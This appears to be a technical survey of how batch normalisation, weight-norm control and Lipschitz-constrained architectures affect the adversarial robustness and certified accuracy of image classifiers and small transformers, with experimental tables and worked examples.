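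*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) offers a second explanation, that batch normalisation makes networks rely more on non-robust features. A feature here is any function g of the input, and it is useful if its average agreement with the label, E[y·g(x)], is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each input. A faint texture, for example, can be useful without being robust. Under this explanation, other normalisation layers that help networks learn non-robust features should harm robustness similarly.

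The third explanation is a mismatch of statistics. Attacked images produce activations with different means and variances from those of ordinary images, so statistics computed on one kind are wrong for the other. If this explanation is right, correcting the statistics should restore robustness, and layers that store no statistics should avoid the problem.

### Normalisation without a batch

Layer normalisation distinguishes between these explanations because it uses no batch statistics. Group and instance normalisation also work within a single input, the first on groups of channels and the second on each channel separately. Benz and colleagues trained seven networks with each type of normalisation and without any. The table gives, for four of these networks, the percentage accuracy first on ordinary inputs and then under a Euclidean attack of size 0.25.

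| Normalisation | VGG16, SVHN | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 / 62.2 | 91.9 / 34.0 | 92.2 / 29.2 | 71.6 / 28.0 |
| Batch | 96.4 / 52.9 | 93.7 / 28.6 | 95.6 / 9.2 | 76.5 / 19.5 |
| Layer | 96.2 / 59.6 | 92.5 / 28.9 | 90.4 / 7.2 | 71.1 / 17.4 |
| Group | 96.2 / 59.5 | 92.8 / 26.7 | 92.6 / 6.4 | 74.7 / 20.3 |
| Instance | 96.6 / 47.4 | 90.7 / 13.4 | 93.4 / 10.8 | 68.0 / 13.7 |

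Every type of normalisation lowered robust accuracy in all seven networks. Therefore, neither interactions between examples in a batch nor incorrect stored statistics can fully explain the drop, at least for ordinary training. The result agrees with the prediction about non-robust features.

Benz and colleagues tested their explanation further by measuring how much the direction of the loss gradient changes when they add a little noise to the input. Throughout ordinary training, the direction changed more in networks with batch normalisation, so these networks were less linear near the data. They also found that networks without batch normalisation struggled to learn from data that contained mainly non-robust features.

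Evidence from other kinds of image damage is mixed. Benz and colleagues argue that noise mainly destroys non-robust features, while fog and low contrast destroy robust ones. Consistent with this, their networks with normalisation did worse on noisy images and better on foggy or low-contrast ones. In Galloway and colleagues' study, however, batch normalisation improved a WideResNet's accuracy on low-contrast images by 4.9 points but reduced VGG8's by 4.4.

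None of these tests explains how normalisation favours non-robust features. It may amplify directions in which the data hardly vary, which would let a network use a faint pattern without large weights.

### Replacing the stored statistics

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, tested the mismatch by normalising each attacked batch with its own mean and variance instead of the stored values, leaving all trained weights unchanged. For a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. For a ResNet18 on ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 4.4% to 19.0%. The gain under attack was much smaller for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, from 53.7% to 57.6%.

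Replacing stored statistics with batch statistics also changes the function under attack. A perturbation computed for the network with stored statistics may fail on the altered network merely because the two networks differ. A fair test has to give the attacker gradients that include each image's effect on the batch statistics. The defence is also impractical when images arrive one at a time.

These results complicate Soleymani and colleagues' suggestion that exponentially growing Lipschitz constants partly explain the vulnerability. Their theorem concerns statistics computed from the attacked batch, yet Awais and colleagues found that networks were more robust with such statistics than with stored ones.

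More recently, *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) proposed computing the layer's statistics with estimators that pull noisy values towards a common one. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 64, this raised accuracy under an attack of size 0.03 from 0.19% to 32%. Accuracy was still 8.4% under an attack ten times as large. Such a slow decline can mean that the attack fails to find the worst perturbations, so the improvement should be tested with stronger attacks.

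### Mixing ordinary and attacked images

In adversarial training, the effect of batch normalisation depends on the training images. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommended batch normalisation for adversarial training on ImageNet and put ordinary and attacked images in the same batch. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, later found that this mixture reduced robustness. Under a 2,000-step attack of size 16/255, their ResNet-152 reached 20.9% accuracy when trained on both kinds of image and 39.2% when trained on attacked images alone.

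They blamed the use of one mean and one variance to describe two different distributions. Giving each kind of image its own batch normalisation layers, an idea from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), raised robust accuracy to 38.3% without removing the ordinary images from training. The network had to use the layers for attacked images to reach that figure, and it reached 79.3% on ordinary images with the other set. But nobody knows in advance which kind of image the network will receive, and so which layers it should use.

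Separate layers differ in their gains and shifts as well as their statistics. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) tested the two parts separately and found that two sets of gains and shifts performed about as well as two complete layers. The benefit therefore does not require separate statistics, which weakens the mismatch explanation. The paper proposes instead that classifying ordinary images and classifying attacked ones are two tasks that each need their own parameters.

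Batch normalisation can improve robustness when training uses only attacked images. Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with attacks of size 16/255. The table gives ordinary accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Training images | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
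|---|---|---|
| Attacked only | 55.8 / 21.3 | 66.4 / 24.3 |
| Ordinary and attacked | 81.1 / 16.5 | 51.3 / 12.5 |

Sridhar and colleagues attribute the improvement in the first row to easier optimisation. Training on strong attacks is unstable, and the gradients were smaller and steadier with batch normalisation. In one MNIST setting, the network without it failed to train.

They also found that batch normalisation raised certified accuracy from 25.3% to 27.1% on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation size of 8/255, when they trained with bound propagation. A weak attack cannot explain this gain, so batch normalisation does not always make networks less robust.

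### Adversarial training without batch normalisation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* that networks performed much better without batch normalisation layers. They trained on ImageNet with equal weight on ordinary and attacked images and a perturbation size of 8/255. For ResNet50, removing batch normalisation raised ordinary accuracy from 59.3% to 74.1%. Accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent rose from 13.6% to 22.5%, and under AutoAttack from 6.2% to 9.4%.

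The experiment used both clean and attacked images for training, a setting in which batch normalisation also did badly in the other studies. It did not test whether removing the batch normalisation layers helps when all training images are attacked. The replacement networks still used a form of normalisation, weight standardisation, which subtracts the mean of each unit's incoming weights and rescales them to a fixed spread, thereby fixing their Euclidean norm. The experiment therefore compares normalising activations with controlling each unit's weight norm.

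Wang and colleagues also tried instance normalisation in a smaller network, ResNet26. Accuracy under projected gradient descent was 10.6% with batch normalisation, 11.1% with instance normalisation and 12.2% with standardised weights. Avoiding batch statistics thus accounted for only part of the modest improvement seen with standardised weights.

The measured margins were also larger without batch normalisation, at 0.47 compared with 0.32 in ResNet26. These margins are differences between predicted probabilities, so they depend on the scale of the scores, as does another measurement in the study, the change in predicted probabilities under attack. Neither result shows that the normalised margins were larger.

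### Training only the normalisation layers

Batch normalisation layers typically contain less than 0.2% of a network's trainable parameters, according to Vlaar (2025), but they can have a considerable effect. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) took networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 and then adversarially trained only these layers. This gave moderate robustness, whereas the same training from random weights gave no meaningful robustness. The features of a normally trained network therefore contain enough information for a partly robust classifier if the network scales and shifts them differently.

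Zeise and Vlaar (2025), in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, study these layers by applying adversarial training or pre-training to only part of the network. They vary how the layers are trained but do not compare networks with and without them, so the "outsized effect" does not show whether removing the layers would make a network more robust.

### Accuracy, learning rate and attack strength

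Batch normalisation usually raises ordinary accuracy, and more accurate networks may be less robust for reasons unrelated to normalisation. The layer normalisation results partly answer this objection. On ImageNet, ResNet50 had slightly lower ordinary accuracy with layer normalisation than with no normalisation, but its robust accuracy was still more than 10 points lower. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also finds that removing batch normalisation improves robustness but noticeably lowers test accuracy.

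In Galloway and colleagues' VGG networks, depth changed robustness about as much as batch normalisation did. At about 90.4% ordinary accuracy, an 11-layer network without batch normalisation had 53.7% accuracy under attack, while an 8-layer network with it had 40.6%. But a 13-layer network without it had 91.7% ordinary accuracy and only 40.3% under attack, less than the 43.8% of an 11-layer network with batch normalisation.

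The learning rate is another possible cause of the lower robustness, since batch normalisation allows larger steps. Galloway and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with longer training and an initial learning rate ten times as high for the networks with batch normalisation. At depths of 8, 11 and 13, these networks were still 10 to 15 points less accurate under attack than those without it. A poor choice of learning rate is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the rates cannot be matched exactly because the effective rate also depends on the size of the weights before each normalisation layer.

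A difference in margin scale can make an attack that follows the loss unreliable. If the scores are very large, the loss is almost flat for correctly classified examples, and its gradient may be too small to use even though the boundary is close. Benz and colleagues therefore also used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works with differences between scores, and found almost the same gap. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ perturbations of size 1/255, batch normalisation reduced accuracy from 49.3% to 36.4% under projected gradient descent and from 49.2% to 36.6% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

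Galloway and colleagues checked for misleading gradients by transferring attacks between networks. On ImageNet, perturbations made for VGG11 without batch normalisation left the normalised version with 42.4% accuracy, while perturbations made for the normalised version left the unnormalised one with 58.8%. They took this as further evidence that the network without batch normalisation is more robust. However, Benz and colleagues found that attacks made on networks without batch normalisation generally transfer better, so the difference may reflect a stronger attack instead of a weaker target. In the VGG13 results, for instance, perturbations from the unnormalised VGG11 left the unnormalised VGG13 with 37.8% accuracy and the normalised VGG13 with 42.9%. With perturbations from the normalised VGG11, the unnormalised VGG13 did better, at 58.2% against 45.0%.

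*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduced nearly all image classifiers without robust training to below 10% accuracy, which leaves little room to compare them. Liang and Huang's tests avoid this problem by using AutoAttack with a smaller perturbation, of size 1/255. Running the same attack on matched pairs would test batch normalisation in ordinary training better than the 20-step attack of 2019 did.

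## Training networks with controlled norms

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained without deliberate control of their norms. Researchers can control norms with a penalty that discourages large values or a hard constraint that forbids them. A stronger attack may erase a gain in accuracy under attack, but not a gain in certified accuracy, provided the program computes the bound correctly. Networks with controlled norms often also have unusual activations, losses or optimisers, so an improvement does not always come from controlling the norm.

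### Path-SGD

Path-SGD, the update rule that Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro proposed because ordinary gradient steps depend on rescaling, adds no penalty to the loss. It divides the step for each weight w_e by a number κ_e that depends on the rest of the network:

w_e ← w_e − (η/κ_e) · ∂ℓ/∂w_e.

For the ℓ2 path norm, κ_e is the squared product of the other weights on a path, summed over all paths through w_e. A weight with a large κ_e strongly affects the path norm, so it takes a smaller step. The rule approximates steepest descent with respect to the path norm.

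The network f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁) shows why rescaling no longer matters. Suppose we want to raise f at the input (1, 1). The outgoing weight of the first hidden unit has a gradient of 7 and a κ of 3² + 4² = 25, so it changes by 7η/25 = 0.28η. If we multiply the unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the gradient becomes 70 and κ becomes 2,500, so the change is 0.028η. The outgoing weight is also ten times smaller, so it changes by the same percentage as before. The incoming weights also change by the same percentage as before, so the two networks still compute the same function after the step.

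One extra forward and backward pass, with squared weights and an input of all ones, gives every κ_e and takes about as much computation as adding one example to the batch. *Path-SGD* reports gains over stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad on image benchmarks, and Biswas cites a later variant that worked well in deep residual networks. These gains are in optimisation and ordinary accuracy. The rule does not limit the path norm, so it provides no certificate.

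### Spectral norms and power iteration

A spectral penalty needs the largest singular value of each weight matrix W, together with the input direction v and output direction u that belong to it. Power iteration finds them as follows:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv and scale it to length 1 to get u.
3. Compute Wᵀu and scale it to length 1 to get a new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then take the length of Wv as the estimate.

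Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. For the first layer of the small network, with rows (3, 4) and (1, 0), starting from v = (1, 0) gives an estimate of 3.16. One round raises it to 5.034, close to the true value of 5.037. The iteration converges more slowly when the two largest singular values are close together. During training, one round per update is usually enough because the weights change little between updates and each update can start from the previous v.

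*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares older rules for using the result with two that it introduces, the spectral hammer and the spectral cap. The table shows the effect of applying each rule once to a matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 0.5.

| Rule | New singular values |
|---|---|
| Weight decay of 10% | 3.6, 1.8, 0.45 |
| Spectral norm penalty of 10% | 3.6, 2, 0.5 |
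| Spectral normalisation to 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.125 |
| Orthogonalisation | 1, 1, 1 |
| Spectral hammer with limit 1 | 1, 2, 0.5 |
| Spectral cap with limit 1 | 1, 1, 0.5 |

The spectral norm penalty shrinks only the largest singular value and does not enforce a limit on it. Spectral normalisation enforces a limit but also shrinks singular values that were already below it. The hammer sets the largest singular value to the limit but can leave the second-largest above it. The cap lowers every singular value above the limit and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

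By themselves, spectral penalties have a poor record against attacks, as the experiments of Tsuzuku and colleagues and of Liang and Huang showed.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) combined spectral normalisation with adversarial training in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*. They extended the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro to the error under particular gradient-based attacks. For an attack that takes one Euclidean gradient step of length ε, the bound's product of spectral norms gains an extra factor of

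1 + (ε/g) · Π‖W_i‖ · Σ_i Π_{j≤i} ‖W_j‖,

where g is a lower limit on the length of the loss gradient. The factor appears because noise in the weights also changes the direction of the attack, and a short gradient changes direction easily. The proof requires smooth activations. With ten layers of spectral norm 1, the factor is 1 + 10ε/g. With a spectral norm of 2 in every layer, it is about 2.1 million times ε/g, so the theory gives a strong reason to limit the norms.

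They also developed an efficient way to normalise convolutional layers with any stride and padding. In their experiments with several architectures and forms of adversarial training, spectral normalisation generally reduced the robust generalisation gap and improved test accuracy under attack. The norm constraint is a plausible cause of the improvement, since the comparisons kept the architecture fixed. However, they tested robustness only with attacks, and their bound also covers only the stated attack, not the worst perturbation.

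### A proximal step for the path norm

The path norm is awkward to use as a penalty because it is not differentiable where a weight is zero. In their 2020 paper on networks with one hidden layer, Latorre and colleagues address this with a proximal method. Each update takes a gradient step on the ordinary loss, then searches for weights that are close to the result but have a small path norm.

This second problem separates into one small problem per hidden unit. Suppose that after the gradient step a unit has outgoing weight x and incoming weights y_j. The new weights v and w_j minimise

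½(v − x)² + ½Σ(w_j − y_j)² + λ|v|·Σ|w_j|,

where λ combines the strength of the penalty with the step size. The signs stay the same, and if all weights are positive, the solution satisfies

w_j = max(0, y_j − λv) and v = max(0, x − λΣw_j).

Each side of the unit therefore shrinks in proportion to the size of the other. For the first hidden unit of the small network, with x = 1, y = (3, 4) and λ = 0.1, the outgoing weight falls to 0.31 because it multiplies two large weights, while the incoming weights hardly change, at 2.97 and 3.97. The unit's contribution to the path norm drops from 7 to about 2.1.

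Incoming weights below λv become zero. A binary search finds how many remain, and a closed formula then gives the solution. With one output and n inputs, the calculation takes on the order of n·log n steps per hidden unit. Unless the whole unit is removed, at most 1/λ² of its incoming weights can remain, which is 100 for λ = 0.1.

Latorre and colleagues tested the proximal method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). It reached a lower penalised loss than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They then compared the path norm with an ℓ1 penalty on all weights and with a hard limit on each layer's ℓ∞ operator norm. Each of the three preserved the best ordinary accuracy at some strengths. Under projected gradient descent attacks, the path norm and the layer limits gave clearly lower error than the ℓ1 penalty, but the path norm had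 "only a slight advantage" over the layer limits.

The small difference makes sense because, for networks with a single output, limiting the path norm allows the same functions as limiting the product of per-unit ℓ1 norms. Training under layer limits can produce weights that make the two bounds nearly equal. The comparison also used only an attack, although the path norm would have allowed certificates for ℓ∞ perturbations.

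For deeper networks, the proximal problem has no convenient solution. Latorre and colleagues (2023) first separate the signs of the weights from their sizes. For non-negative weights the path norm is a smooth polynomial, so forward and backward passes through a modified network can solve the problem approximately. They report that on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the penalty worked better than weight decay for fully connected networks and made them more robust to wrong training labels. When labels were noisy, the proximal method outperformed plain backpropagation through the penalty. They also tested robustness to random image noise, but neither kind of robustness implies resistance to adversarial attacks.

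### ℓ1 weight normalisation

Biswas simplifies the penalty by changing how the network represents its weights. Each unit's incoming weights are a direction with ℓ1 norm 1 times a length, and all units in a hidden layer share the same length g_k. In the all-ones pass, every unit of a layer then has the same value, so for K layers the path norm is

‖g_K‖₁ · |g_1| · … · |g_(K−1)|,

where g_K lists the separate lengths of the output units. Computing it takes K numbers instead of a pass through every weight.

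Biswas compared the path-norm method with ℓ2 weight normalisation plus weight decay on 30 tabular datasets, using 2,000 training examples from each and networks with three hidden layers of 500 units. The path-norm network had the lower test error or loss on 21 datasets, by more than 0.01 on 15 of them. The ℓ2-normalised network was better by more than 0.01 on three.

A second experiment makes it easier to tell which component helped. All the networks had the same residual architecture, with ten hidden layers and paired ReLU units, and were trained on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images. The "tighter bound" is Biswas's version of the path norm for paired units.

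| Penalty | Weight normalisation | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weights | ℓ2 | 0.315 | 0.492 | 83.5% | 1.10 |
| Path norm | ℓ2 | 0.217 | 0.439 | 85.9% | 1.35 |
| Tighter bound | ℓ2 | 0.083 | 0.403 | 86.4% | 1.25 |
| Tighter bound | ℓ1 | 0.112 | 0.419 | 85.9% | 1.25 |
| Tighter bound, shared lengths | ℓ1 | 0.098 | 0.408 | 85.9% | 1.00 |

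Replacing the penalty on squared weights with one based on paths raised test accuracy by two to three points. Changing from ℓ2 to ℓ1 normalisation did not help, though sharing lengths made training faster. The path penalties improved accuracy by allowing a much better fit to the training data, which outweighed an increase in the gap between test and training loss from 0.177 in the first row to 0.320 in the third. The experiments measured only ordinary accuracy and loss, so they do not show whether the smaller path norms also made the networks harder to attack.

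### Penalties on the function instead of the weights

Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, begin with a norm of the function itself. They treat a convolutional network with suitable smooth activations as a member of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions in which the norm ‖f‖ limits how quickly f can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖x − x′‖.

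Rescaling the weights does not change f, so it does not change this norm. Nobody can compute the norm exactly, but it can be bounded. If an attacker can change the output by 3 with a perturbation of length 1, then ‖f‖ is at least 3. The length of the gradient at any input gives another lower bound, and the spectral norms of the layers give an upper bound.

Adversarial training and gradient penalties therefore push down lower bounds on ‖f‖, and spectral penalties push down an upper bound. Either approach can fail on its own, because the network may be steep at inputs that were not checked, or the upper bound may fall while the function's slopes stay the same. Bietti and colleagues recommend combining the two. In their experiments, the approach helped on small datasets and against attacks, but such measurements do not certify the norm.

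### From Parseval networks to exact constraints

Parseval networks, from 2017, push every singular value towards 1. Their penalty on each weight matrix is

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

which is zero only if the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, show that a gradient step on this penalty, with β and the learning rate both 1/2, changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Repeating these steps to convergence after every weight update would take too long, so in practice the matrices are only close to orthogonal and their spectral norms may exceed 1. A certificate then has to use the actual norms.

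Later methods build layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. If every layer has this property, so does the whole network. One approach computes the weight matrix from unrestricted parameters θ through a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential

W = exp(θ − θᵀ).

With two inputs and two outputs, this is a rotation, and θ determines the angle. Training can use ordinary gradient descent on θ, but it must evaluate the formula in every forward pass and differentiate through it. After training, most methods can compute W once and store it, so predictions take no more computation than usual.

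Convolutions are harder to constrain. Some methods use the Fourier transform to turn a convolution into separate matrix multiplications, which they can then orthogonalise. This adds a forward and an inverse transform to every layer, even after training. Other methods use layers that are only almost orthogonal and divide the weights by a simple bound on their norm.

Another approach trains the orthogonal matrices directly. It removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, then rotates the matrix in the remaining direction. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) makes this efficient enough for large networks. The rotation uses a matrix exponential, which a few terms of its series approximate well at small learning rates. This requires at most five extra matrix multiplications per update, and a full correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

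### Why ReLU loses gradient norm

A classifier with a Lipschitz limit of 1 has a certified radius of margin/√2, so its margin has to grow as steeply as the limit allows to certify the largest radius. At the same distance from the decision boundary, a network whose margin grows at a slope of 0.5 gets half the radius of one whose margin grows at a slope of 1.

ReLU makes a slope of 1 hard to maintain. As the gradient of the output passes backwards through the layers, each orthogonal layer preserves its length, but an inactive ReLU has a slope of zero and removes its part of the gradient. The gradient therefore keeps its full length only if its components at the inactive units are already zero. This holds when all units are active, but the network is then linear in that region.

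The absolute value |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, and a ReLU network can represent it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer has weights 1 and −1 and the second has weights 1 and 1, so each layer has a spectral norm of √2. Dividing both layers by √2 reduces their norms to 1, which satisfies the constraint, but the network then computes |x|/2, which has only half the permitted slope.

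GroupSort, an activation function introduced in 2019, divides the units into groups and sorts the values in each group. For example, if the first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting them in descending order gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. A second layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then returns |x|. Sorting only changes the order of the values, so it preserves the length of both the activation vector and the gradient. It still makes the network nonlinear because the order depends on the input.

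Brau and colleagues cite a proof that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate every single-output Lipschitz function when distances are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The result does not immediately extend to the Euclidean distances that most certificates use.

Skip connections also solve this problem, because a residual layer can compute x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope has magnitude 1 everywhere except at zero. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any scalar function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed, bounded set. ReLU is therefore a poor choice in a plain stack of constrained layers, but not in every constrained architecture.

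### Certified accuracy in practice

A constraint alone does not produce useful certificates, because a network with tiny slopes may also have tiny margins. If a network has Lipschitz constant 1, certifying a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) requires a margin of at least 0.2. Training therefore has to reward margins of this size, as Tsuzuku and colleagues' method does.

Brau and colleagues illustrate the effect with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the decision boundary was only about 0.07 away. A constrained network had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image.

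The table gives CIFAR-10 results, in percent, from the comparison by Hu and colleagues. All certificates are for Euclidean perturbations. "Extra images" means additional training images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
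| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, extra images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 256 million | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and 57.0% ordinary accuracy. BRONet reached 40.7% certified accuracy with extra images and 37.6% without them. A separate network that Hu and colleagues trained for radius 1 had 22.4% certified and 41.0% ordinary accuracy, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for an earlier constrained network. The two-billion-parameter model took 17.8 minutes per epoch on a machine with eight H100 processors, and BRONet, with 86 million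 parameters, took 10.5 minutes.

These networks all have tightly limited Lipschitz constants, so lower norms do not explain the progress since 2021. At a similar size and without extra images, LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was only 0.6 points higher than BRONet's. Extra images added 7.7 points for BRONet and 6.0 for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. Within LipNeXt, how neighbouring image positions exchange information mattered far more than the activation. The network shifts some of its channels by one position instead of using convolutions. Removing these shifts lowered certified accuracy from 73.2% to 53.6%, while replacing the activation with sorted pairs lowered it by only half a point.

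The loss function also affects the trade-off between accuracy at small and large radii. AOL has the highest accuracy at radius 108/255 among the networks trained without extra images, but the lowest ordinary accuracy in the table. According to Brau and colleagues, raising the temperature in a margin-based loss improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

### Comparison with adversarial training and smoothing

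Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reaches 74% accuracy under attack. Training it took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Such records normally refer to ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, whose Euclidean length can be about 12 times the radius of 36/255 used in the certified results. Conversely, a certified Euclidean radius of 36/255 guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 0.65/255. The 74% and LipNeXt's 81.7% are therefore not directly comparable.

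*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced BRONet, includes a more direct comparison. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255, BRONet's accuracy fell to 21.0%, because a certificate for one norm is a weak defence against large perturbations in another. Networks trained with bound propagation for that attack had certified accuracies of up to 35.3%, but their accuracies without an attack were only about 50%. At size 2/255, BRONet's accuracy under attack was 68.8%, and the best certified accuracy in the comparison was 62.7%.

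Randomised smoothing certifies Euclidean radii without controlling any weights. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the top class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The formula is itself a Lipschitz certificate, because averaging over the noise makes Ψ⁻¹ of each class probability change at a rate of at most 1/σ, however steep the original classifier is.

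On ImageNet, smoothing has reached much higher certified accuracy than constrained networks. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) certified 71% accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 by removing the noise with a diffusion model before passing the image to an existing classifier. LipNeXt reached 41.2% at a much smaller radius. However, smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image and its certificates hold only with high probability, while a constrained network gives a deterministic certificate in one pass. Hu and colleagues note that the chance of a false certificate is usually kept below 0.1%, and that most evaluations of smoothing use no more than 1,000 images.

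*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names these two approaches as the leading ones for Euclidean perturbations. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combined them by using a Lipschitz network as the base classifier and including its Lipschitz constant in the calculation of the certified radius. This brought the estimated certified accuracy closer to the accuracy under projected gradient descent, though the paper describes the estimate as an approximation, not an exact guarantee.

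Certificates also depend on the program that computes them. For example, stopping power iteration too early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one published method exposed exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. Brau and colleagues raise a similar concern about the low-precision arithmetic used to train LipNeXt.

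### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz bounds

In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, small weight matrices are not enough to limit how sharply the output changes with the input. Attention layers use the input both to compute the attention weights and as the values being weighted, so their slope has no global limit. Newhouse and colleagues therefore changed the architecture as well as constraining the weight matrices.

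Initial experiments on simpler networks showed that the choice of optimiser mattered. The Muon optimiser makes all singular values of an update roughly equal, so the update's spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. With weight decay of strength λ, a matrix of spectral norm w has a norm of at most w(1 − λη) + η after the next step. This bound equals w when w = 1/λ, so ordinary weight decay prevents a norm that starts below 1/λ from exceeding it. The more common AdamW optimiser does not provide such a limit.

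Newhouse and colleagues trained 1,600 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text. Weight decay and spectral normalisation reached the same loss with a lower Lipschitz bound when used with Muon than with AdamW. Spectral normalisation and the two versions of the spectral cap gave the best trade-offs between loss and bound. On CIFAR-10, all three had lower bounds than Muon with ordinary weight decay and came within one percentage point of its accuracy.

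The adversarial test compared two CIFAR-10 networks, each with about 45% accuracy on unperturbed images. One, trained with Muon and the spectral cap, had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other, trained with AdamW and weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. The attack applied perturbations of increasing Euclidean norm to 2,000 test images. The capped network's accuracy fell more gradually, and fooling it took larger perturbations. Its average probability for the correct class was lower before the attack but also fell more slowly.

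The networks differed in both the optimiser and the constraint, so the improvement may not be due to the norm alone. The bounds differ by a factor of about 500, but the true Lipschitz constants need not differ by as much, because a product of layer norms can be far larger than the true constant. The robustness figures were measured using an attack and are not certified.

The smaller bound could still support useful certificates. Newhouse and colleagues measure lengths by root mean square, so converting to Euclidean length multiplies the bounds by √(10/3,072) for ten outputs and 3,072 inputs, giving about 0.87 and 435. A margin of 1 would certify a radius of 0.82 in the first network and 0.0016 in the second, in the units of the network's input. The actual radii depend on the margins, which may well be smaller in the constrained network because it is less confident.

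For transformers, they removed layer normalisation and scaled attention scores by 1/d instead of the usual 1/√d, where d is the dimension of the vectors being compared. They also changed the skip connections. An ordinary connection computes x + block(x), and if the block returns its input unchanged, the output doubles at every layer. With N layers, they instead used

((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x),

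which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if the block does. The attention layers meet this condition only while the activations stay small, so the bound grows quickly once the weight limits exceed 1.

On Shakespeare's text, a transformer with two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next token with 60% accuracy. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline. The baseline used AdamW and may not have been well tuned, so the comparison does not prove that the Lipschitz constraint improved the model.

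The results were much worse for transformers with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. The weight limits in the table refer to the root-mean-square version of the spectral norm.

| Model | Weight limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
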